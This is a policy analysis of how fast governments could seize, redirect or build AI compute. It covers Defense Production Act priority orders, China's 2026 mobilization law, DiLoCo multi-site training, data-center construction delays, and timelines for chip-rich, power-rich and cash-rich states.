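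The legal steps can be quick. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) gives a company 15 working days to accept or reject an ordinary priority order, and 10 for one with the highest rating. In an emergency the order can set a shorter limit, with a minimum of 12 hours if a hazard is imminent and six if the emergency has already happened (Federal Register, *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations*, 2014).

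Priority orders should work best against cloud companies, which already sell computing time. Normally, a company may reject an order for a service it doesn't perform, and a developer that uses its data center only for its own models could argue that this applies to it. The government would then need the allocation power, which CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests saving for an emergency. Rozenshtein expects a company that disputes an order to comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and to ask a court to suspend the order. Courts can sometimes do that within days.

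A government may be able to make a company comply just by threatening to use the Act. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. That dispute was about terms of use rather than chips, but a government could put the same pressure on a data center owner.

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress passed a stopgap funding law, which was signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date to 11 December. A House bill would renew the Act for five years but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according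 to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That restriction would cause little delay in a real crisis, since the president can declare a national emergency.

China's government has broader powers. A revised National Defense Mobilization Law took effect on 1 October 2026, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The state can invoke the law when China's "development interests" are under direct threat. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026) interprets this as probably allowing mobilization short of war, and notes that the state can now "expropriate" private property instead of only requisitioning it. Article 8 brings AI into the mobilization system, according to Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization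 Law* (2026). Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes an earlier draft that also put data and software under the same priority supply rules as materials and energy.

The law is only two months old, so nobody knows how fast it would work on a data center. It also doesn't apply to chips in other countries, and ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the compute available to Chinese companies was rented abroad.

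### How long a takeover would take, and what it would cost

Nobody seems to have published a measured time for moving a large cluster from commercial service to a state project, but some of the steps are short. An operator can within minutes stop sending customers' requests to a site. A training set of 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes up about 120 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can deliver in under three hours.

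Adapting the state's training software to unfamiliar chips and networks takes longer, and so does securing the site against theft of the model. A reasonable guess is that training could start in two to six weeks. Inference could start within days if the model already runs on that kind of chip. Installing a new cluster of 50,000 to 110,000 chips takes about three months, even when the building and the chips are ready.

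The cost depends on which chips the government takes. Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion at Epoch AI's typical price of $38 billion per gigawatt. Written off evenly over five years, that is nearly $800 million a month, so a government that borrowed the site for three months would owe at least $2.4 billion.

The customers would lose more than that, because they couldn't easily find other chips during a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone should add 23 million in 2026. Colossus 2 is only about 3% of the total, but most of the loss would fall on the few companies that use it, including Anthropic and Cursor. Their next model would be delayed if the site was running a training job, and users would get slower answers or none if it was serving the public.

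### Training one model at several sites

A government that took over one of the largest American sites might not need a second. The Abilene campus has about ten times the compute of the largest clusters of mid-2024. Pooling compute across sites matters more for a state whose chips are spread out. China built many data centers quickly and now has spare capacity, which the authorities want to link into one national network. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, citing Reuters, lists network delay between sites and the mix of chip types as the main hurdles.

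In ordinary training, all the chips update the same model together. After each step, which may take a few seconds, they exchange corrections, and none can begin the next step until the slowest has finished. This works within one site that has very fast links. Training across distant sites needs enormous bandwidth, and a fault at any site stops all of them.

Google DeepMind has developed a method called DiLoCo that needs far less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends only the change in its copy. A central program combines the changes and sends back an updated model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the newest version, in which the groups never wait for one another. The model is split into 24 pieces, and each group exchanges only one piece per step. The central program gives more weight to groups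 that have processed more text.

The Google team compared eight such groups with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training in groups gave about the same results on standard tests with roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth. The team also mixed two kinds of Google's TPU processors, one 18% slower than the other, and added random speed differences of 10%. When every group waited for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without waiting, they were always busy, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short pause that let slower groups join in brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

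Another experiment is closer to what a government would do if it borrowed chips as they became free. The team trained a small model on four groups of chips and added up to twelve more groups for half of the computation. With all twelve, training took 62% of the original time. That is about the best possible, because half the work at normal speed takes 50% of the time and the other half at four times the speed takes 12.5%. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%.

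Splitting a run also reduces the time lost to broken chips, although this probably matters less than the team's headline figures suggest. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, and found that ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time and training in eight separate groups 88%. But in Meta's Llama 3 run, interruptions occurred at a rate of about one per chip every six years. At that rate, about 870,000 real chips would fail as often as 150,000 simulated ones. With 150,000 simulated chips, ordinary training did useful work 88% of the time and split training 98%, so splitting would save a cluster of 870,000 real chips about a tenth of its time.

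All of these models are much smaller than frontier models. DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The Chinese company Meituan has a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 100 times as many. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 3.2 terabytes, so exchanging one twenty-fourth of the parameters at each step means sending about 133 gigabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site needs about 107 gigabits per second in each direction, and ordinary training would need 24 times as much. The 107 gigabits per second is 20 to 50 times what the regional test used, but a large data center can lease that much long-distance fiber capacity.

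Bandwidth therefore probably wouldn't stop a state from pooling a few large sites. It is less certain that the resulting model would be as good as one trained at a single site. The Google team found that its method did better relative to ordinary training as models grew, but that trend covers only models of up to 9 billion parameters. Each site also has to be large enough to train a full copy of the model at a useful speed, so hundreds of small data centers would add little. The team tested only Google's chips, and a state that mixed Nvidia and Huawei processors would need two versions of its training program that gave nearly identical results.

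If some customers stay on the borrowed sites, the exchanges between sites compete with those customers' traffic. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) proposes checking how much an exchange would slow the commercial service before allowing the exchange to run.

Inference avoids nearly all of this. A single server or rack answers each request, so sites don't have to exchange anything while they work, and one site can use Nvidia chips while another uses Huawei's. Engineers have to adapt the model to each type of chip, and every extra site that holds a copy is another place to steal it from. But a government that wanted to run many copies of an existing model could use almost any modern AI chip it could get, and could add sites one at a time.

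### Which construction delays respond to law or money

The table sorts the main delays by how much time an emergency program might save. The usual times, except the one for the environmental statement, come from the measurements and forecasts in earlier sections. The emergency times are rough estimates, except for ASML's own target.

| Delay | Usual time | With emergency powers and money |
|---|---|---|
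| Federal environmental impact statement, where a project needs one | 18–36 months | Close to zero |
| New buyer's wait for AI chips to become available | A year or more | Weeks to months |
| Large gas turbine, order to electricity | 6–7 years | About 2 years |
| First building of a data center on bare land | About 16 months | 8–12 months |
| Construction of a US fab | 24 months | 13–18 months |
| Assembly and testing of an EUV machine | 22 weeks | 15–16 weeks |
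| Blank wafer to finished rack | 25–40 weeks | Almost the same |
| Ramp of a new fab | 1–2 years | Almost the same |

Changes in law can speed up permitting more than any other step, and Oracle's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how long permits can delay a project. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect no power there until 2029.

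The developers had planned two gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which emit much less but still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Congress could remove most of these obstacles with one law, but crews would still have to lay the pipe.

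A government can also save time by paying before it knows whether the project will succeed. Epoch AI argues that investors expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. A state that commits the whole sum at the start can skip the pauses between steps and start on permits before the money arrives. Epoch still doubts that lead times can shrink enough to prevent a slowdown, and says there is little evidence on how much time extra spending saves.

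Priority orders move one buyer ahead in the queue, which delays the others. If the US government claimed a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would take under eight months to get enough chips to match Colossus 2. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the Defense Production Act already allows such purchases. GE Vernova makes enough turbines for a 2.67-gigawatt plant, the size of Chevron's, in about seven weeks. Commissioning them could still take 18 months, so the table allows two years.

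These orders don't apply abroad, so they can't put the United States ahead of other buyers at TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML. The same problem affects smaller parts. A large transformer can't ship without bushings, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for those from the German company Reinhausen. Hitachi Energy announced a new transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and doesn't expect to open it until 2028. Buyers now pay deposits of 10–15% to hold a place in line for on-site power equipment, and a government could easily do the same.

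Longer working hours help, but they explain only part of Taiwan's lead in fab construction, because its builders are also more experienced. Prefabricated parts also speed up data center construction, but by less than it may first appear. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey within four months, using precast concrete and factory-built sections. The shell went up very quickly, but late deliveries then delayed the work by two months, and crews were still installing chillers in December. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building took 10 to 11 months, which is still fast.

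Higher wages and on-site housing can attract skilled workers to a project, as they did at Abilene, but in the short run most of those workers come from other projects. POWER Orlando's *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by Allianz Research that the United States is short of about 439,000 skilled construction workers. An emergency program could move electricians from building shopping malls to building data centers within weeks, but training new electricians takes years.

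A government could do the least to speed up the steps inside fabs and machine factories. ASML's customers have accepted less testing so that it can cut its build time by about 30%, but a second cut of that size would be harder. A chipmaker can rush a few wafers by moving them to the front of the line at every machine, but rushing all of them would speed up none. Yield improves only as engineers finish wafers and study what went wrong, and each round takes months.

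### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to lease land to companies for gigawatt-scale AI data centers, according to the American Public Power Association. In July the Trump administration replaced that order with one on permits. It told agencies to exempt qualifying projects from long environmental reviews and offered loans, grants and tax incentives, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan*.

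The five largest sites are not evidence of whether the July order worked, because builders had started all of them before it was issued. The order may do little for most projects, because a data center on private land with no federal money usually needs state and local permits, which a federal exemption doesn't affect. It should help most on federal land.

In March and April 2026 the administration gave the Energy Department power over priority contracts under the Defense Production Act, and the president then declared grid equipment, gas infrastructure and other energy supplies essential to national defense (Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*). Such declarations allow loans, purchases and subsidies. But ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* reported that the orders named no projects, budgets or award dates. The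 law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* says that support under the Act doesn't cancel other legal requirements, so a subsidized plant still needs its permits.

The fund that pays for these subsidies is also small. It can carry over only $750 million from one year to the next, about 2% of the cost of a gigawatt data center. Congress can appropriate much more, as it did in the pandemic, when a single law added $10 billion.

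Stricter rules for grid connection requests have had the most visible effect of any measure. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large new loads, nearly five times the state's record demand. Texas now charges developers at least $100,000 for a grid study and requires proof that they control the site. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative requests have started to slow. This should shorten the wait for serious projects, though nobody has yet measured the effect.

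### Local opposition and dropped projects

Opposition to data centers spread quickly in 2026. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to freeze new construction, and at least four Indiana counties had adopted freezes. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank and Foxconn are clearing land for a small Stargate site, banned future data centers. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban.

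Local opposition has so far stopped few large projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the counties with freezes had no data centers, and that developers planned less than 5 megawatts in all of Maine. Developers often withdraw a proposal before a vote they expect to lose and file it again in a friendlier county. Opposition matters more in cases like New Mexico, where it can slow a project that already has funding and a customer.

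Dropped plans don't always mean lost capacity either. In early 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. POWER Orlando's article attributes this to stalled talks over financing and the timing of the electricity supply. Microsoft then took a 900-megawatt site next door, the same size as the abandoned expansion.

Smaller companies struggle more. Core Scientific, which was building a campus in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave, first promised to begin delivery by mid-2025. After permit problems, bad weather and a redesign for Nvidia's newer chips, it moved the date to the end of the year. Satellite images from October showed buildings that still had no chillers.

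### Are half of planned US data centers delayed or canceled?

The research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated in February that 30–50% of the world's large data center capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open before the end of the year. It counted at least 16 gigawatts in about 140 projects, of which 5 gigawatts were under construction and the other 11 had only been announced. The widely repeated claim that nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 are delayed or canceled misstates this estimate, which was for the whole world.

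The first news stories mostly kept to this. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) said that up to half of the world's projects could face delays, though Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, added that some might never be built. On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States alone, about 12 gigawatts, in a story about Chinese electrical parts. Other outlets then made the claim stronger. TechSpot wrote that 30–50% of AI data centers planned in the US would be "delayed or canceled", but used the worldwide count of 16 gigawatts and 140 projects. In October, POWER Orlando repeated the claim in an article written for a crane and rigging company, citing a consultancy's blog.

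Sightline's original estimate is also hard to reconcile with its construction figures. If 30–50% of 16 gigawatts were late, 8 to 11 gigawatts would open on time. But Sightline found only 5 gigawatts under construction and gave a typical building time of 12 to 18 months, so a project that hadn't started by February was unlikely to finish by December. Either the delays would be worse than Sightline estimated or it had missed some construction.

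Knuhtsen and colleagues think it missed a lot. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction, though that total may include buildings due after 2026. Over the previous six months, their own forecast for year-end 2026 had changed by about 1% for capacity that the big cloud companies build for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for capacity that others build to rent out. A stable forecast doesn't show that the buildings opened on time, and SemiAnalysis sells the forecast.

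The five sites that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 gigawatt in 2026 offer an independent check on Sightline's range. All were behind schedule, and two of the five, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, will not reach that level in 2026. That share, 40%, is in the middle of the range. But both sites had at least 760 megawatts of facility power by late November. The missing capacity is only 3–9% of the 5 gigawatts forecast for the five sites together, and nobody canceled any of them.

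These are flagship projects with rich owners, so the other 135 or so have probably done worse. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late, and a similar or higher share could plausibly be late in 2026. The evidence for mass cancellation is much weaker than the evidence for delay. Most of the canceled projects that Knuhtsen and colleagues examined had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid, so they were never likely to open in 2026.

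## How fast could a state turn latent capacity into frontier training or mass inference?

A state with a stockpile of AI chips could run more than a million copies of an existing model within three months, and could have enough electricity to train a frontier model in a little over a year. A state with plenty of electricity that still has to buy its chips needs about a year and a half. One that starts with only money needs two and a half to three and a half years. The largest AI data center has been doubling its compute about every seven months, so a state that starts late and copies today's largest data center will finish well behind the leader.

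### What one large site could train or serve

Colossus 2's chips could perform 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second in June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Over 90 days, they could perform at most 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations. No training run reaches that maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 30% of peak speed, a 90-day run would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

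That is ten times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its research, which puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow almost tenfold in the 17 months after Grok 4's release in July 2025, so a frontier run in late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, though companies seldom publish the real figures.

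The 30% is an assumption. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) and the *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, both use 40%, which would raise the total to 6.8 × 10²⁷. A run that needed 16-bit numbers throughout would get half as many operations.

A smaller cluster can do the same training run if it takes longer. Running Colossus 2's 1.11 million H100-equivalents for 90 days provides about 100 million H100-equivalent days of compute. Dividing that total by a cluster's size in H100-equivalents gives the number of days it would need.

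| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Days for 5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1,475,000 | 68 |
| Stargate Abilene, all eight buildings | 1,019,000 | 98 |
| One Abilene building | 127,000 | 790 |
| Huawei's Horinger, August 2026 | 81,000 | 1,240 |

Estimating inference capacity takes more assumptions. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for every parameter the model uses. If a large model uses 100 billion parameters per token, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If the chips also reach only 5% of their peak speed, because they spend most of their time fetching the model from memory, Colossus 2 at its June 2026 size would produce about 550 million tokens per second. That is enough to run 11 million copies of the model at once, or about ten per H100-equivalent. Each copy would write 50 tokens per second, several times faster than a person reads.

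A billion ordinary chat users who each need 10,000 tokens a day would need 10 trillion in total, about a fifth of what the site could produce, though the site would need some spare capacity for busy hours. An AI agent that works around the clock writes 4.3 million tokens a day, as much as 430 of those users need.

These inference figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction. Doubling the parameters a model uses per token halves the number of copies, and the calculation ignores that agents reread long documents as they work. But the difference between training and inference is too large for such errors to change the conclusion. One Abilene building would need more than two years for the training run, and it could run over a million copies of an existing model as soon as it opened. A state that already has a good model, or can download one, will therefore reach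 mass inference long before it can train its own frontier model.

### A year for every tenfold rise in compute

The best-known general estimate of these delays comes from Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times, which proposes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. The essay bases this rule on the main constraint at each level of spending and how long it takes to overcome. The last column of the table gives later evidence on each entry.

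| Main constraint | Compute investment | Epoch's lead time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero | Still right for up to a few thousand chips |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Too short for a new buyer in late 2026, who waits a year or more |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 16 months for the first building at Abilene |
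| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | 21 months at Colossus 2, 29 at Abilene, 32 at New Carlisle |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | About 2 years | 9–20 months where TSMC is putting tools in buildings already under way (company forecast) |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About four and a half years from announcement to volume production in Arizona |

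The rows for construction have held up well. The entry for buying chips is the most outdated, because Epoch based it on the lead times of Meta and other established customers, and did so before memory makers had sold their 2027 output. The entry for power plants is now too short for anyone who needs large gas turbines and isn't already in the queue.

Build times for very large data centers vary more than Epoch's range of two to three years. The timelines Epoch tracks run from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI (2025) reported in a newsletter headline that gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build. Three of the five sites it was then watching have since passed a gigawatt of total facility power, but only Colossus 2 did so within two years, taking under 16 months. New Carlisle took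 about 25 months and Abilene about 29.

The figure of a year per tenfold increase in spending comes from comparing renting chips for $30 million with building a new fab for $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps up and takes four to five years longer. The steps are uneven, since going from a $3 billion data center to a $30 billion one adds about a year, while going from a $30 billion fab upgrade to a $300 billion new fab adds two or three.

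Longer lead times slow growth because investors wait for returns on one step before funding the next. Few would commit all the money at the start, and Sam Altman's attempt to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024 met with disbelief. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected one around 2035 after accounting for longer lead times.

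The essay concedes several objections. Better tests of a model's value might let investors judge returns before deployment. Lead times can shrink, as Colossus 1 showed, especially if a government spends heavily up front. Robots and AI systems might also speed up design and construction, although Epoch calls this very speculative. The effect might also be smaller, at four months for each tenfold increase instead of eight. Elsewhere the essay gives a year instead of eight months, so the rule is rough.

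The point about up-front spending matters most for a state, because spending up front lets a government work on every item in the table at once. It then has everything when the longest item is finished, and gets the shorter ones earlier.

### What a crash program could add, and when

Suppose a government has money, political backing and legal priority over other buyers, and places all its orders on the first day of such a program. The table shows what would arrive in each period, assuming the state can get chips at all.

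| Time from decision | What the program adds | Critical path |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Chips already running elsewhere, and racks in stock for a finished building | Legal orders and adapting software |
| 3–12 months | Chips taken from current production, in warehouses, tents and nearly finished halls | Cooling and on-site power |
| 1–3 years | New campuses, more packaging, new tools in fab buildings that already exist | Substations and turbines for most sites, high-bandwidth memory for new chip buyers |
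| 3–5 years | New fabs reaching full output | Delivery of lithography machines, installation and the ramp |

In the first three months the program can build almost nothing, but it can change who uses the existing chips, which is a large gain in a country with a big AI industry. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI compute under one organization would multiply the compute available to the largest project four or five times. Training compute has grown by about that much each year, so consolidation alone would bring the largest training run forward by about a year.

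Between three and twelve months in, legal priority matters most. A state could use it to get enough chips for a site like Colossus 2, but finding sites with enough power to run them would be harder. The state would probably use up the warehouses with good grid connections first, and then depend on how many small turbines and engines it could take from other buyers.

New campuses on bare land start to open after about 16 months and keep growing until the third year. Chipmaking tools ordered on the program's first day also begin to make wafers in this period, if a fab building was ready for them. A fab begun on bare land would reach full output in about the fifth year at the earliest, and only if an experienced chipmaker ran it.

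If a government waits to see how the first year goes before ordering transformers, lithography machines or fab construction, it delays every later step by a year.

Berg and Ho estimated how far such a program could go in the United States. They assumed spending of about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as the Apollo program at its peak, and found that this would buy enough compute by the end of 2027 for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. That is 40 times the Colossus 2 example and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. A second method, extrapolating Nvidia's sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States.

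The chip count in this estimate still looks reasonable a year and a half later, since the world's stock at the end of 2025 and Nvidia's 2026 output total about 43 million H100-equivalents. The power figure looks much too low. Berg and Ho put the need at 7.4 gigawatts, partly by assuming that the chips draw only 40% of their full power, though data centers typically average 60–80%. At Colossus 2's ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23 gigawatts of IT power. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.7 gigawatts. More efficient chips will need somewhat less power, but a run of this size would still use most of the country's AI data centers and have to be split among dozens of sites.

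Berg and Ho also name two reasons for doubt. A government might start such a program because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off many of the chips. Developers also don't normally scale up a thousandfold at once. They first train smaller models to find out what breaks, and those trials have to come one after another. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected.

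### Three states with different shortages

The timeline depends heavily on what a state already has. The examples below estimate when each of three states could run a million copies of a model, which takes about 100,000 H100-equivalents on the assumptions above, and when it could gather the million H100-equivalents needed for a frontier training run of 90 to 100 days.

The chip-rich state has a million H100-equivalents in warehouses, one finished hall with cooling, and 300 megawatts of spare electricity. Running all the chips would take about 850 megawatts of IT power, or 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts in total. Its spare electricity could run about 270,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2's first cluster. SpaceX needed 91 days to install that many, so within about three months the state could run 2.7 million copies of an existing model.

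It then needs another 700 to 1,000 megawatts. Shutting down a smelter or steelworks would free both electricity and a substation, and small turbines could supply the rest of the power. Crusoe took 13 months to build 360 megawatts of gas power at Abilene, and xAI added much more than that in nine months. The full million chips could therefore be running after 12 to 16 months. Waiting for them may not be worthwhile, since the 270,000 chips that start in month three could finish the same training run in about a year. The state would probably use those early chips for experiments and smaller models instead, because a design fixed in month three would be well out of date by month fifteen.

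The power-rich state has 2 gigawatts of spare generation and empty cooled halls, but only 50,000 H100-equivalents. It could run half a million copies of a model at once, but the training run would take five and a half years. Nvidia makes a million H100-equivalents in about 16 days, so the state's wait for chips would come mostly from its place in the queue rather than from manufacturing time. If the wait is a year and installation takes another four or five months, the state would have a million after about a year and a half. If it could get chips from existing stock, this would fall to four or five months. If it were refused chips, it would have to rely on its own chip industry, if it has one, and China's has been slow to close the gap.

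The cash-rich state has $50 billion but no site, no place in any queue and no spare power. At Epoch's 2025 estimate of $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, $50 billion would buy about 1.7 gigawatts, slightly more than Colossus 2. In the first three months, the state can rent perhaps a few thousand chips. If it found small turbines in time, it would open its first building after 18 to 20 months, and by then it could run over a million copies of an AI model.

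A million H100-equivalents is about the capacity of the whole Abilene site, which took 29 months to build. If the state depends on new grid transformers instead of turbines, getting the transformers alone takes almost three years. The state also has to find construction workers, usually a few thousand for a gigawatt site according to Epoch AI, and engineers who have trained large models, few of whom are looking for work.

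| State | A million copies of a model | A million H100-equivalents running | Critical path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-rich | 3 months | 12–16 months | On-site power and cooling |
| Power-rich | About 18 months | About 18 months | Place in the queue for chips |
| Cash-rich | 18–20 months, or about 3 years on grid power | 2.5–3.5 years | Campus construction or transformers |

These times come from real projects by very capable companies, and a government doing this for the first time would probably be slower. Each state would also need a few weeks of testing before a large run and about three months for the run itself. A cloud company in a friendly country might lease the cash-rich state a whole site, as SpaceXAI leases capacity to Anthropic, but that country's government could block the lease.

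### Chasing a moving record

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the compute of the largest data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continues and a builder takes 16 months to copy today's largest site, the record will double 16 ÷ 7 = 2.3 times in that period. That is a factor of 4.9, so the finished copy will have about a fifth of the compute of the new leader.

Sixteen months is optimistic, because the companies that took 16 months had only their first building running by then. Colossus 2 took 21 months to reach its present size. The record doubles three times in 21 months, so a copy that took that long would have an eighth of the record when it was finished. A copy that took 29 months, as Abilene did, would have about an eighteenth.

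The growth rate is uncertain because Epoch AI's best estimate, 3.3-fold a year, is based on only ten data points, several of them for the same sites. When Epoch varied the data at random to allow for errors, the estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. After 16 months of growth at those rates, the copy would have between a third and a ninth of the record capacity. Epoch has since lowered two of the ten data points, both for Prometheus. Even so, the fitted line gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for early December 2026, almost exactly what Colossus 2 has.

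Known projects suggest a smaller gap than the trend line does. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then projects 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, in November 2027 and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028. A copy of today's Colossus 2 that opened in April 2028 would have 40% of Hyperion's compute. Known projects are probably a better guide to April 2028 than the trend line, since any site that sets a record then must already be under construction. Large sites also tend to open late, which would narrow the gap further.

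A builder would also fall less far behind by matching the power of today's record site instead of its chips. According to Epoch AI, record power has doubled every 10 months, more slowly than record compute, because each generation of chips does more work per megawatt. A builder who matched today's 1.25 gigawatts and filled the site with the chips on sale in 2028 would have about a third of the record power after 16 months, and about a third of the record compute if the leaders used the same chips.

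A builder that starts in December 2026 and takes 16 months would have to plan for about 7 million H100-equivalents to match the trend line when it finishes. At Colossus 2's ratio of power to compute and Epoch's typical cost, that would require around 6 gigawatts of IT power and $230 billion. The cash-rich state's $50 billion would cover about a fifth of the cost.

### Does latent capacity belong in the balance between states?

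In Gan's model of a pause, a follower with more compute catches up much sooner. This shows why analysts care about the compute a rival could bring into use, though they disagree about how much of it to count.

The case for counting only working compute is mainly about time. If very capable AI arrives in 2027 or 2028 and the first state to have it gains a lasting advantage, a campus that opens in 2029 is too late to matter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat AI chips as the coming currency of national power, and warn that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, could upset the balance between the great powers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* applies this worry to nuclear deterrence, which works because no state can destroy all of its enemy's weapons in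 a first strike. If a large lead in AI made such a strike possible, a war could be over in hours, before the loser could finish its data centers or spend its remaining money.

An early lead in working compute may also grow. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company's compute will increase 3.4-fold a year until December 2027. At that rate, a rival that matched the leader's December 2026 compute 16 months late would have about a fifth of the leader's compute by then. AI 2027 also forecasts that the leading company will move a growing share of its compute from serving customers to automating its own research. If that speeds up research a great deal, a one-year head start in compute could become a much longer lead in research.

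Writers on the other side point to how quickly states can replace or redirect compute. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how long military strikes on AI infrastructure would delay a state in reaching a set level of AI. In the model, destroying even 90% of a state's chips caused little delay, because on current trends each year adds more compute than the year before. Destroying the main chip and packaging plants early caused a delay nearly ten times as long. Destroying them in the last year before very capable AI made much less difference, because the defender had already installed most of the chips it needed.

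In the same model, the attacked state could almost cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centers and chip plants by giving 90% of its surviving compute to its leading developer, to use only for research. Overall, the author describes strikes as a delay of roughly one to five years.

These results support both sides, depending on how close the decisive moment is. Years before it, the ability to make and install new chips matters more than the chips already running, but shortly before it the running chips matter more. The model assumes that a government under attack would keep paying for new data centers after private investors fled, and its assumptions about software progress come from the group behind AI 2027. Slower software progress would make latent capacity matter for longer.

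Algorithmic progress is the other main argument for giving less weight to working compute. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that new algorithms are reducing or bypassing the compute that forecasters once expected to need, which undermines predictions based on hardware. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives the example of DeepSeek, which had few chips but combined published Western techniques and in January 2025 released a model that rivaled the best American ones. But the article concludes that when everyone can use the same ideas, the contest depends on infrastructure, people and how fast each side turns ideas into working systems. That conclusion supports converting latent capacity quickly more than it supports ignoring compute.

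Better algorithms also help the state with more chips. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a given model, a small cluster can train that model sooner, while a large cluster can train a better one. Algorithmic progress therefore helps a state a lot if it needs a particular ability, such as finding software flaws or running its administration with AI agents, but much less if it has to keep up with the leader.

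Much of the dispute is therefore about how long the contest will last. New capacity can work only for the share of the contest that remains once it comes into use. The table gives that share for four kinds of latent capacity, assuming the contest ends at a fixed date.

| Latent capacity | Time until it works | 2-year contest | 5-year contest | 10-year contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in stock and a finished building | 3 months | 88% | 95% | 98% |
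| Land, power and a firm chip order | 16 months | 33% | 73% | 87% |
| Money only | 30 months | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| A new fab, at full output | 60 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |

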